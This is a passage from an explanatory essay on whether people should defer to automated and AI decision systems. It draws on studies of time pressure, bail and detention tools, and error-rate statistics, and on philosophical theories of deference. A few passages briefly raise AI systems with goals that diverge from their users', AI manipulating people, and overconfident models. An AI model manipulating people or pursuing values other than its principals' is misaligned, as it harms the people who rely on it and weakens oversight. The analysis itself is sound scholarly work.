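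An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found a much smaller effect. Each participant worked both with and without time pressure, and the share of flawed advice they followed rose only from 51% to 56% under pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after it was removed. If that also happens in workplaces, staff who learn to follow a system in emergencies may keep following it when they have more time.

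Giving people more information about the system doesn't seem to prevent the effects of time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had participants accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants with 12 seconds to decide judged the advice less accurately than those with 25 seconds. A display that showed more of the system's reasoning helped in general, but it did not prevent the loss of accuracy under the shorter deadline, perhaps because reading an explanation also takes time.

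Relying more on a system when rushed can also be perfectly sensible. Suppose a person and a system each estimate a quantity, with independent errors and no tendency to go too high or too low. The most accurate combination gives the system's estimate this weight:

weight on the system = (person's average squared error) ÷ (person's average squared error + system's average squared error)

If the person and the system are equally accurate, the system's estimate should get half the weight. If haste doubles the person's average squared error, it should get two-thirds. So Rosbach and colleagues' finding that the pathologists gave the AI system's estimates more weight under time pressure does not by itself show bias. With or without time pressure, they gave the system's estimate slightly less weight than their own, which is about right for independent advice of similar quality. A more worrying result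 is that when bad advice misled them, it led them further from the truth if they were in a hurry, though it did not mislead them more often.

The same caution applies to the word "over-reliance", which researchers use for accepting incorrect advice. Anyone who always follows a system accepts all of its incorrect advice, so they get the worst possible over-reliance score even if the system is right 99% of the time and nobody could do better. An assessment of the policy has to weigh over-reliance against under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

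Time pressure can also change how much time the system saves. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider varied how quickly customers arrived and how good the participants' algorithm was. Participants followed the advice more often when they were busier and when the algorithm was better. But they worked faster than people without an algorithm only when they were busy and the algorithm was good, although working faster would have benefited them in every condition. People can lose the time that advice saves by deciding whether to follow it. A standing policy removes that decision, which is an advantage if the algorithm is good. With the inferior algorithm, participants made slightly worse recommendations than people who had none.

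Time pressure may not always change decisions. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 military cadets and officers either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. They reported that neither the deadline nor AI advice affected how often participants attacked, but with only 36 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had AI advice, rating their responsibility at 69 on average, compared with 75 without it, on a scale from −100 to 100.

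Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from people who are new to the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices. Experience may help, but not reliably. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists depended less on the system, but a 1998 study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem the automation hadn't flagged.

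People who think of themselves as experts may also reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser always gave a recommendation. For the others, it gave none on two of the first six decisions, after telling them it would advise only when its input was likely to help. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own expertise highly, 38% switched to the recommended option if the adviser had always given advice, and 53% did so if it had sometimes withheld advice. Among everyone else, the acceptance rates were 73% and 68%, a difference that chance could explain.

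Besides catching errors, a system that leaves doubtful cases to people might therefore lead confident staff to listen to it more on the remaining cases. But all the advice in this experiment was sound, and the adviser stayed silent at random. Wolczynski and colleagues did not vary the time available or test whether people would also become more willing to follow bad advice. Rejecting the advice also wasn't always a mistake, because each problem had two good answers and the adviser sometimes recommended the one the person hadn't chosen.

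### The same mistake in every case

A system can be more accurate than the people it replaces and still do more harm in total, because it repeats the same mistakes. If a formula overrates the risk from defendants without a fixed address, it does so in every courtroom that uses it, whereas judges err in different directions and some of their mistakes cancel out.

Suppose 62 judges with equal caseloads share a bias toward strictness that lowers their release rates by 2 percentage points. Each judge also has a personal leaning, typically 10 points in either direction. A formula would be too strict by 5 points in every courtroom. In a single courtroom, the judge's typical error is √(2² + 10²), or about 10 points, compared with 5 for the formula. Across the city, the personal leanings mostly cancel, so the judges' typical error falls to √(2² + 10²/62), or about 2.4 points, while the formula's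 error stays at 5. Deferring to the formula would make decisions more consistent across courtrooms but would worsen overcrowding in the city's jail.

When decision-makers err in different ways, their errors can cancel out in totals, such as the number of people in jail or of ambulances on the road. This doesn't help a defendant whom a harsh judge wrongly detains, but differing errors do help people who get more than one chance. Suppose five employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same test, it is 1 in 5. Similarly, an appeal is not an independent second chance if the person who hears it defers to the system that made the original decision.

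Bias in a system's recommendations affects decisions even when people are free to override them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. This effect was separate from that of the risk prediction behind the recommendation. Officials can therefore change many decisions by changing the threshold between "release" and "detain" recommendations, without learning anything new about any defendant.

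*Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that a risk assessment tool used by immigration detention officers stopped recommending release in June 2017. Recommendations to detain became much more common, and the officers' freedom to disagree did little to check the change. Officers were only slightly more likely than before to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release.

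Human errors also follow patterns. The unsuccessful bail judges tended to put too much weight on the same things, such as an out-of-state address, and averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most judges share. A system's repeated error is easier to correct, because an organisation that finds it can fix it everywhere at once instead of retraining 62 judges. So even if individual judges are erratic, the bias argument for deference over many cases depends on whether the system's bias is smaller than the one people have in common.

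### Which overrides should an organisation restrict?

The hiring and bail studies give good grounds for restricting overrides in those settings, where overrides did harm on average. They don't justify banning overrides of every automated system. Whether the exceptions people catch outweigh their mistaken overrides depends partly on the system's accuracy, and in both studies the tool made useful predictions. Neither study varied how long people had to decide, so an emergency service can't assume that the results apply to it.

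It would be hard to let only the best judges override the formula. Angelova and colleagues estimated that one in ten judges overrode it well, but could not reliably identify which ones, even with about 600 cases per judge. Most organisations will have fewer. Override rates don't help, because good and bad judges overrode the formula about equally often.

It may be easier to restrict the reasons for an override. An organisation could follow the system by default and list in advance the facts that justify an exception. Each should be something that the system doesn't use, that anyone can verify in the time available, and that nearly settles the case. On an emergency line, "the patient is talking" would qualify, but "the caller doesn't sound worried" would not. The organisation could also cap the number of exceptions, so that managers save them for their strongest cases. Hoffman and colleagues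 mention theoretical work in which a cap is sometimes the best policy, but they did not test one. Aviation is much stricter about collision warnings. Pilots must generally obey them at once, partly because the crew of the other aircraft may be acting on a matching instruction.

Institutions that restrict overrides shouldn't settle disagreements about values by accident. A court could let judges decide what share of defendants to release and use the formula only to rank defendants by risk. Judges who wanted to be more lenient could then release more people without having to guess which ones were lowest risk.

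An organisation that has never measured its overrides doesn't know whether they do harm. It can start by recording the system's output, the person's decision, the reason for any override, and the outcome. To estimate what would have happened without the overrides, it can assign cases to staff at random, much as the bail court did. If overrides prevent more harm than they cause, the bias argument is no reason to restrict them.

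## Can deference be justified when we know little about the system or the cases to come?

The third common reason to defer is that a policy gives people something to act on when they don't know enough to judge a case themselves. Dispatchers are often in this position because they can't see the patient. But whoever writes the policy knows even less, since the calls haven't come in yet. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that people who delegate to an AI system typically have to commit before the particular problems arise. A standing policy is therefore a bet that the system will do better, on average, than the alternatives in future cases.

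### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has handled 300 cases without a mistake. Its error rate could still be above zero. If it made mistakes in 1% of cases, it would get through 300 in a row without one about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it made mistakes in 2% of cases, it would do so only about 0.2% of the time. Statisticians conventionally rule out error rates that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time, which leaves rates below about 1%. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer for other numbers of cases:

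upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without a mistake

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in their own patients. It works for more than 30 cases. An organisation would need about 30,000 error-free cases to show that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, so few organisations can rule out rare disasters this way. Somebody also has to check the cases, because unnoticed errors make a record look better than it is.

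The formula assumes that the cases are independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports on three trials in which young children had their teeth varnished, often several times, and none had a bad reaction. A child who tolerates one application may well tolerate the next, so the researchers recalculated the limit for different degrees of similarity between outcomes for the same child. The same problem arises if a system's 300 clean cases are five prescription renewals for each of 60 patients. If each patient's five renewals were bound to turn out alike, the record would amount to only 60 independent cases, and the limit would be 5% instead of 1%.

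An overall limit can also hide a weakness in one group. Drug-safety specialists apply the formula separately by characteristics such as sex and age, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 30 of the 300 cases involved children, the limit for children is about 10%. If none did, the record sets no limit for children.

The mix of cases may also change. Suppose emergency-call software makes mistakes in 0.5% of ordinary calls and 20% of calls from very noisy places. If 1% of calls were noisy during the trial, the software's error rate would have been about 0.7%. In a flood that made 15% of calls noisy, the rate would rise to 3.4%. Emergencies tend to produce unusual cases, so a record from quiet months is weakest as evidence about emergencies, when people most need the policy. A software update can make the record just as unrepresentative.

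Treating the 1% limit as an estimate would be a mistake. If staff make mistakes in 0.6% of cases, an organisation that assumed the worst about the new system would reject it, even though it might well make fewer mistakes than the staff. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that this kind of caution can backfire. One common method, which starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, gives an estimate of 1 in 302, or 0.33%. Another standard starting assumption gives half that.

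Winkler and colleagues therefore advise people to start from what they already know. This can also raise the estimated error rate. If similar systems have usually made mistakes in 5% of cases, an organisation might give that history as much weight as 100 cases with five mistakes. Adding the 300 clean cases would give an estimate of 5 in 400, or 1.25%, which is above the supposed upper limit.

### Earning deference in stages

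Utah has agreed to let a company, Legion Health, use AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions, with less human review as the system builds up a record. In early December 2026, Legion still planned to start the pilot that year, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the system must exceed 98%. Reviewers check the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample each month.

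The system can pass the first stage with up to four disagreements. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about one time in eight. The second stage is more demanding, but a system with nine disagreements, the maximum allowed, could have a true disagreement rate of about 1.6%. Agreement with a physician also doesn't guarantee that the system is right.

The system may only renew existing prescriptions, and may not change doses or renew controlled substances or antipsychotics. It must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. These exceptions make the policy a rebuttable presumption, but most of them depend on the system detecting the condition. If one patient in 100 shows signs of mania, the first 250 requests will include only two or three such patients,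 and a system could miss one of them and still pass easily.

### Experts that doubt themselves

People need more than a record of right and wrong answers to decide what to do with a system's probabilities. Philosophers have developed several principles for deferring to an expert's probabilities. The expert can be a person, software or anything else that might be better informed. The best-known principle, Reflection, requires people to adopt the expert's probabilities once they learn them. For example, if they learn that the expert gives rain a 70% chance, they should do the same.

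Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* why Reflection fails when the expert may doubt its own expertise. Suppose a hospital has two diagnostic systems and regards the more reliable one as the expert, but doesn't know which that is. System A gives an 80% probability that it is the more reliable one. On the supposition that A is the expert, Reflection requires the hospital to adopt A's probabilities, including the 80%. But on that supposition, the probability that A is the expert must be 100%. So the hospital can't follow Reflection if it thinks the expert might have such doubts, however good the expert is.

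One repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. System A would then also be at 100%, which removes the contradiction. But New Reflection also allows people to defer to a source they know is always on the wrong side.

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's probabilities settle any decision, given one's own goals. Herrmann and colleagues give an abstract example that could describe an emergency call. Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a 50% chance of cardiac arrest. The right response is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so deciding alone is worth 0 on average. The table shows what happens if the dispatcher defers to the expert in that example, or to an "anti-expert" that Dorst and colleagues describe.

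| Actual situation | Expert's probability of an arrest | Result of deferring | Anti-expert's probability of an arrest | Result of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 80% | 1 | 20% | −1 |
| No arrest | 10% | 1 | 80% | −1 |

The expert is never certain, but it always favours the right response, so deferring to it is worth 1. The anti-expert always favours the wrong response, so deferring to it is worth −1. New Reflection permits deference to both, whereas Reflection permits it to neither, because this expert gives a probability of 80% only when there is an arrest, and a dispatcher who knew that and saw the 80% should be certain there is one.

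### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues found a condition, total trust, that separates the two cases correctly. In symbols, it requires that

E<sub>π</sub>(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. Here E(X) is the expert's estimate of the quantity, and E<sub>π</sub> is the estimate of the person who is considering whether to defer. So if a dispatcher totally trusts some software and learns that it expects a helicopter to save at least ten minutes, the dispatcher should also expect to save at least ten minutes. The dispatcher doesn't have to adopt the software's exact figure.

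Dorst and colleagues proved that people totally trust an expert if and only if, in every possible decision, they expect the expert's choice to be at least as good as their own. Half of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose the software sometimes expects a helicopter to save at least ten minutes, and in those cases the dispatcher expects it to save only seven. Suppose also that a second option is certain to save nine minutes and that the software's estimates for the helicopter never fall between nine and ten. The software will choose the helicopter when its estimate is ten minutes or more, and the certain option otherwise. Each time it chooses the helicopter, the dispatcher will expect to lose two minutes. The dispatcher would do better by always taking the certain option, so they shouldn't leave this decision to the software.

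Trusting an expert's probabilities doesn't always justify letting the expert decide. Dorst and colleagues constructed a case with three possible situations, in which a person defers to the expert about how likely any event is, even given other events. The expert will accept a gamble that wins 29 in one situation and loses 3 or 13 in the others. The person expects the gamble to lose 0.26 on average, so they shouldn't let the expert take it. A system that is trustworthy on yes-or-no questions may therefore be a bad guide to decisions with several outcomes and uneven stakes.

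Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. One measure is not enough, because someone can expect an expert to have a smaller average squared error on every yes-or-no question and still have good reason not to leave every decision to that expert. So a vendor who shows that a system beats human staff on one accuracy score has not shown that staff should leave every decision to it.

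People who already know a lot about a case have less reason to defer. Another of the theorems implies that a dispatcher can totally trust the expert in the table only if the dispatcher's own probability of an arrest is between 10% and 80%. Suppose the caller's account makes the dispatcher 95% sure of an arrest, and a treatment is worth 1 if there is an arrest and −9 if there isn't. The dispatcher expects to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 by ordering it. The expert would always decline, because its probability never exceeds 80% and the treatment is worthwhile only above 90%. A dispatcher who thought an arrest was 50% likely would also decline, and would lose nothing by deferring.

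### Trusting a system on one question

Hardly any system deserves total trust on everything. As Dorst and colleagues observe, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. This local trust applies only to quantities that depend on the answer to a particular question, such as whether a patient's heart has stopped.

Local trust is easier to justify because the system has to do well only in decisions that turn on that question. An organisation can also test it against outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, it can check whether at least 60% of the calls that the software scored at 60% or more were arrests, and whether no more than 60% of the calls it scored at 60% or less were. It would then repeat the check for other thresholds. (Dorst and colleagues proved that people who prefer the expert's choice in every decision about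 a question must also totally trust it on that question. They conjectured the converse but did not prove it.)

A system can pass this test even if some of its scores are off. Suppose that out of 100 calls, it scores 25 calls at 100%, and all of those are arrests. It scores another 50 calls at 60%, but only half of those are arrests. It scores the remaining 25 calls at 0%, and none of those are arrests. Of the 75 calls with scores of 60% or more, 50 are arrests, or about 67%. Of the 75 calls with scores of 60% or less, 25 are arrests, or about 33%. The system therefore passes, although the calls it scored at 60% should have been scored at 50%.

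Now suppose that sending the full team gains 45 units when there is an arrest and loses 55 when there isn't, so that it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 55%. The results for the 100 calls would be:

| Policy | Calls that get the full team | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the software | 0 | 0 |
| Follow its scores as they stand | 75 | 875 |
| Correct the 60% scores to 50% | 25 | 1,125 |

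Deferring is much better than ignoring the software, but correcting its scores is better still. The theorems compare leaving a decision to the expert with deciding without the expert's help. They don't show that deferring is better than looking at the expert's answer and then using one's own judgment. Dispatchers may not be able to do that well under time pressure, but an organisation that has found the error can raise the alert threshold in advance, so that dispatchers can follow the alerts without correcting anything during a call.

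### When the system has different goals

So far we have assumed that the expert decides with the same goals as the person who defers to it, but a real system may be built around different ones. Even a simple alert can reflect different values if its designers set the threshold as though a missed arrest were much worse than the emergency service thinks it is.

Economists have long studied this problem in companies. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites a 2002 model by Wouter Dessein in which delegating is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person in charge. Herrmann and colleagues object that such models assume people know how the agent's preferences differ from their own, which is unrealistic for AI. They therefore treat both a system's values and its accuracy as uncertain.

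They proved that a person willing to leave every decision to a system must expect its values to match the person's own almost perfectly. On learning which beliefs and values lay behind the system's choices, the person would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions. The proof is by contradiction. If the person and the system still disagreed about two actions, the person could face a choice between just those two, with nothing at stake except in the circumstances where they disagree, and would be wrong to leave that choice to the system.

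A policy for a specified class of cases doesn't have to pass this test, because the troublesome choice may never come up in that class. Deferring is justified there if the gain from the system's better information exceeds the loss from the difference in values. Judged by average payoff, deferring is better in one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples and worse in another.

In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 units, with equal probability. Always opening it brings her 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain before he decides whether to open it for her. If he had Alice's goals, his choices would bring her 2.33 on average. But half the time he gets 4 extra units for opening the box, and half the time he loses 3 for opening it. With these side interests, his choices bring Alice only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

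In the other example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so Alice leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob can again rule out a wrong value, but he cares less than Alice does about large sums relative to small ones. To him, losing $400 is only four times as bad as gaining $25 is good. His choices still bring Alice about $23 a box. With her attitude to money, they would have brought about $29. Alice loses about $6 a box because their values differ, but she is much better off than if she decided alone. (In the paper, Alice also pays Bob $50 each time, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should still delegate. Their scores seem to leave the fee out. It is more than Bob's choices earn her, so at that price she should leave the box shut.)

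### What the system is able to do

A system may also face different decisions from those a person would face. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach. In their example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those three and two better ones. Although they have the same beliefs and goals, Alice averages 0.67 units a box and Bob averages 1.9. Delegating to an agent with greater reach can therefore make sense even if its values differ somewhat from the person's. In the extreme case, it makes sense even if the agent is trying to do harm, as long as its worst option is better than the person's best one.

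Greater reach can also lead to worse results. An AI system may manipulate people in ways that humans can't, or get into high-stakes automated negotiations that humans would have avoided. Someone deciding whether to delegate should therefore compare the system's average results in the cases it would face with their own average results in the cases they would face. If an emergency service tested software that only put alerts on a screen, it would learn little about software that could also redirect ambulances across the region.

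A system's influence can grow even when its formal powers stay the same. *Behavioural feasible set* argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still approve every decision. A policy should therefore state which cases it covers and what the system may do, including which options the system may remove before managers see them.

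### How much do people have to know about the system?

These results rest on the strong assumptions that both the person and the system have consistent probabilities and values, and that both choose whatever has the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, particularly of AI systems based on neural networks, which may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or behave differently in different contexts. They argue that their result about leaving every decision to a system is still informative, because if near-perfect agreement is necessary even with a transparent and consistent agent, an opaque one should be harder to trust.

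That seems a reasonable warning, although the theorem covers only consistent agents. The case for deferring within a scope depends less on this assumption, because an organisation can compare average results without supposing that the system has beliefs or values. But if the system's behaviour depends on context, the average from a trial is a good guide only if the same contexts recur in about the same proportions.

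The assumption that people have well-founded beliefs about the system is much harder to drop. The dispatcher in the first table should defer to the expert because the dispatcher knows how the expert's probabilities relate to the truth. It is hard to know this about current AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that AI models tend to be overconfident even when wrong, and that explanations of their behaviour may not be reliable enough to show how capable they are.

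People can lack information about the case or about the system, and the consequences are very different. Suppose the dispatcher doesn't know whether the software is the expert or the anti-expert. If the probability that it is the expert is q, then

value of deferring = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

A dispatcher who thinks an arrest is as likely as not can expect 0 from deciding alone, so deferring is better whenever q is above 50%. A dispatcher who is 70% sure of an arrest can expect 0.4, so deferring is better only when q is above 70%. The less the dispatcher knows about the call, the less reliable the software has to be for deferring to be better. But a dispatcher who also knows nothing about the software, and so puts q at 50%, gains nothing by deferring except time, which choosing at random would save too.

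Knowing little about a case can therefore be a reason to defer to the system, but only if somebody has good evidence of how the system performs in cases of that kind. This means that knowing little about the system can't be a reason to defer to it.

An organization can get this evidence by alternating between deferring to the system and deciding without it, then doing more of whichever works better. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this and found that a standard learning program settled on the better policy as long as results didn't vary too much from case to case. They also point out that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It is safer to run the system alongside people without letting it affect their decisions, as the Copenhagen trial did when it hid half of the alerts. An emergency service can then compare the hidden alerts with each patient's eventual diagnosis before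 it requires dispatchers to follow any alerts.

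## Must the person in charge keep using their own judgment?

Suppose an emergency service has good evidence that its software recognises a certain kind of emergency better than its dispatchers do. Dispatchers will still form their own opinions about calls, and will sometimes disagree with the software. Philosophers disagree about what a dispatcher should then do. The dispatcher might replace their own opinion with the software's answer, weigh that answer as strong evidence alongside their own opinion, or follow the software out of habit and stop to think only when something seems wrong.

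### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers call the replacement view pre-emption. Its best-known defender is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. His normal justification thesis, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is that an authority is normally legitimate if people are likely to do what they have good reason to do more reliably by following its instructions than by using their own judgment. Such authority varies from person to person. A pharmacologist may not need to defer to the law about which drugs are safe, but should still defer to it on other subjects.

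When a general orders a soldier to hold a position, the soldier gets a reason to stay. According to Raz, the soldier also gets a reason not to act on the thought that leaving would be safer. Raz called a reason not to act on other reasons an exclusionary reason. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, quotes Raz describing it as the "central new idea concerning practical reason" in an earlier book.

In one of Raz's examples, Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment offer, but after a long and upsetting day she is too tired to trust her own judgment. She turns the offer down without concluding that it is bad. Her reason is that she shouldn't act on her own assessment of it that evening.

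Rules work similarly. *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons* (Hatzistavrou, 2012) quotes Raz's remark that rules "mediate between deeper-level considerations and concrete decisions". Someone with a good rule can act without weighing everything again, which saves time and can prevent mistakes. *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making* (Rocchè) treats exclusionary reasons as part of an indirect method, in which people may get better results if they don't look for the best action each time.

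This does not require the authority to be infallible. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, accepts that "even legitimate authorities make mistakes" and holds that people should follow the mistaken instructions too.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption from actions to beliefs. On her view, learning that an authority believes something gives people a reason to believe it, and that reason replaces their own reasons for and against. An organisation that wants its staff to defer needs pre-emption only for actions. In Copenhagen, more than four in five of the alerts shown to dispatchers were false alarms, so a dispatcher could have obeyed every alert while thinking that each was probably wrong.

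### The track-record argument

Raz also argued against partial deference, in what philosophers call the track-record argument. Suppose people know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do, and they have no other information to rely on. If they form their own opinion first and then give some extra weight to the authority's, they will adopt its answer in some disagreements and keep their own in the rest. Raz argued that they will do worse this way than if they had followed the authority every time.

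Some numbers show how much worse. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and every case has two possible answers. On average, 1,000 cases would turn out like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 630 | 270 |
| System wrong | 70 | 30 |

The person in charge and the system disagree in 340 cases, and the system is right in 270 of those, or 79%. Following the system every time leads to 100 mistakes in total. Overriding it in a random half of the disagreements leads to 200, and overriding it in all of them leads to 300.

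Raz wrote that people who contradict the authority keep making mistakes at their usual rate. In this example, however, the person is wrong in 79% of the disagreements, compared with 30% of all cases.

The argument against routine overriding holds even if the system's mistakes and the person's are related. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so whoever is right more often overall must also be right in most disagreements. With these accuracy figures, the system would be right in at least 75% of them, however the mistakes were related.

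### How strong must contrary evidence be?

People sometimes have better grounds for disagreeing than their usual opinion. The standard measure of how strongly evidence counts against the system is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence would be if the system were wrong than if it were right. A system that is right 90% of the time starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, so

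odds that the system is right = 9 ÷ likelihood ratio

If someone who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the system, their opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Dividing the system's 9 to 1 odds of being right by 2.3 leaves about 3.9 to 1, which is the 79% in the example above. Contrary evidence makes the system more likely to be wrong than right only if its likelihood ratio is above 9. If the system were right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to be above 99.

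Suppose an alert for cardiac arrest is right 90% of the time. If the caller sounds calm in 40% of false alerts and 20% of true ones, a calm voice is twice as likely in a false alert, and hearing one lowers the probability that the alert is right from 90% to about 82%. If the dispatcher can hear the patient talking in 30% of false alerts but only 0.1% of true ones, that evidence is 300 times as likely in a false alert, and it lowers the probability from 90% to about 3%.

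The threshold of 9 applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If failing to send the full team to a real arrest is 20 times as bad as sending it for nothing, the dispatcher should send the team unless the odds of an arrest are below 1 to 20. Evidence would then need a ratio above 180 to justify not sending the team, and the patient's voice would still be enough.

Raz's argument assumes that people have no other relevant information. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, calls this odd, because extra information is what makes some disagreements more credible than others. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time has unusually good evidence in 100 of the 1,000 cases, and is right in 97% of those and 67% of the others. If this person overrides the system only when the good evidence contradicts it, the overrides will correct 9.7 mistakes on average and add 2.7.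 The total falls from 100 mistakes to 93, so pre-emption isn't the most accurate policy.

The gain is small, though, and easy to lose. If the person is really right in only 80% of those 100 cases, the same overrides will correct 8 mistakes and add 18, for a total of 110 mistakes. People who can't tell very strong evidence from fairly strong evidence should follow the system.

To allow for bias, Quigley suggests that people could override an authority only when they are, say, more than 75% confident that it is wrong. This must be their confidence after taking the authority's answer into account. To reach it against a system that is right 90% of the time, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 27. Someone who was 75% confident in a different answer before seeing the system's had evidence with a ratio of only 3, and should follow the system.

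### Expected accuracy

Another defence of deference applies the track-record argument to probabilities. A dispatcher who adopts the software's probability of an arrest can expect to be exactly as accurate as the software. If the software is the better judge, any other probability the dispatcher chooses should be less accurate on average.

Critics reply that people could do better than an expert by deferring except when they are certain the expert is wrong. Defenders answer that this requires a reliable way to spot the expert's mistakes, and that anyone who has one is the better judge of those questions, so the expert was never an authority on them. This answer saves the principle but makes it much less useful to a dispatcher, who now has to work out whether the current call raises one of those questions.

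New evidence creates an exception. Imagine an amateur detective who finds a clue that the police have missed. The police may still be the better judges of who committed the murder, even without it. But the amateur can improve on both judgments by estimating what the police would think if they had the clue. This works only if the clue is new to the police and the amateur can tell what it means. If they already have it, the amateur will count the same evidence twice. Similarly, a dispatcher who hears the patient gasping shouldn't treat that as additional evidence if the software is analysing the same sound. When the evidence is new and there's time, it may be best to enter it into the system and follow the revised answer.

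People are also rarely certain that an expert is the better judge. One way of allowing for this is to take an average:

new probability = (chance the system is the better judge × its probability) + (chance it isn't × one's own probability)

Suppose the software puts the probability of an arrest at 80%, the dispatcher puts it at 20%, and the dispatcher is 95% sure that the software is the better judge. Weighting the two estimates by that confidence gives 77%, assuming the dispatcher has no evidence that the software lacks. This is weighing rather than pre-emption, because the dispatcher's own opinion still affects the result. But a difference of three percentage points will rarely change what the dispatcher should do.

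It can be reasonable to stop deferring even to an adviser one trusts almost completely. In a stock example, a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The patient might have been 99% sure that the doctor was the better judge of any medical question, but was even more certain that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority on this question. A policy of deferring to an automated system similarly needs to let the person in charge stop deferring when the output is absurd.

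### Weighing the answer with everything else

On the total evidence view, a person should treat an authority's verdict as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. Lange (2025) defends a version of this view in *Epistemic Deference to AI* for AI systems that have proven more reliable than people in some field. Lange argues that pre-emption, or letting the verdict replace one's own reasoning, is even riskier with AI than with human experts. When a system has an excellent record and nobody can follow its reasoning, people may assume it has already accounted for whatever they have noticed. Human experts may also hesitate or contradict themselves when they are out of their depth, but AI systems often give no such warning. A doctor who gives up a diagnosis in favour of an unexplained output also has no medical reasoning left to fall back on.

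Lange lists four grounds for withholding deference or reconsidering it. They differ a good deal in who could check them during an emergency call.

| Ground | Example on an emergency line | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable | The caller speaks a language that was not in the tests | The service in advance, then the dispatcher at once |
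| The system shows bias or keeps making the same errors | It keeps missing arrests in children | The service, by reviewing many calls |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A doctor thinks the patient has fainted | The dispatcher, if the doctor is already listening |
| The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider | The caller is on a first-aid course and is describing a dummy | The dispatcher |

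If none of these grounds applies, Lange says the user should defer. This is more deferential than the name "total evidence" suggests. A dispatcher who followed the procedure would obey the alert unless one of the four grounds applied, rather than weigh it against every impression of the call. In practice this is a rebuttable presumption, and an organisation could write it down as one.

The list doesn't specify how strong the user's own reasons must be. A caller's calmness might be evidence the software hadn't used, but a likelihood ratio of 2 is far too low to justify an override. Dispatchers also can't tell whether evidence is new without knowing what the system uses. The service can tell them during training that the software analyses the caller's words but not the address, and they don't need to understand how it works.

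Lange also argues that conditional deference preserves people's skills, because they have to stay alert for reasons to withhold it. That is less convincing when they have only a few seconds. A dispatcher who immediately follows nearly every alert gets little practice at recognising a cardiac arrest unaided, and would probably need to practise on recorded calls between shifts.

According to Lange, few current AI systems will easily qualify for deference on this account. A system needs sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when there is a reason not to defer. Greater capability alone doesn't meet the last two requirements. Some narrow-purpose medical imaging systems come close, if they have been through rigorous clinical testing and doctors have a way to question odd results.

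### Knowing when to think

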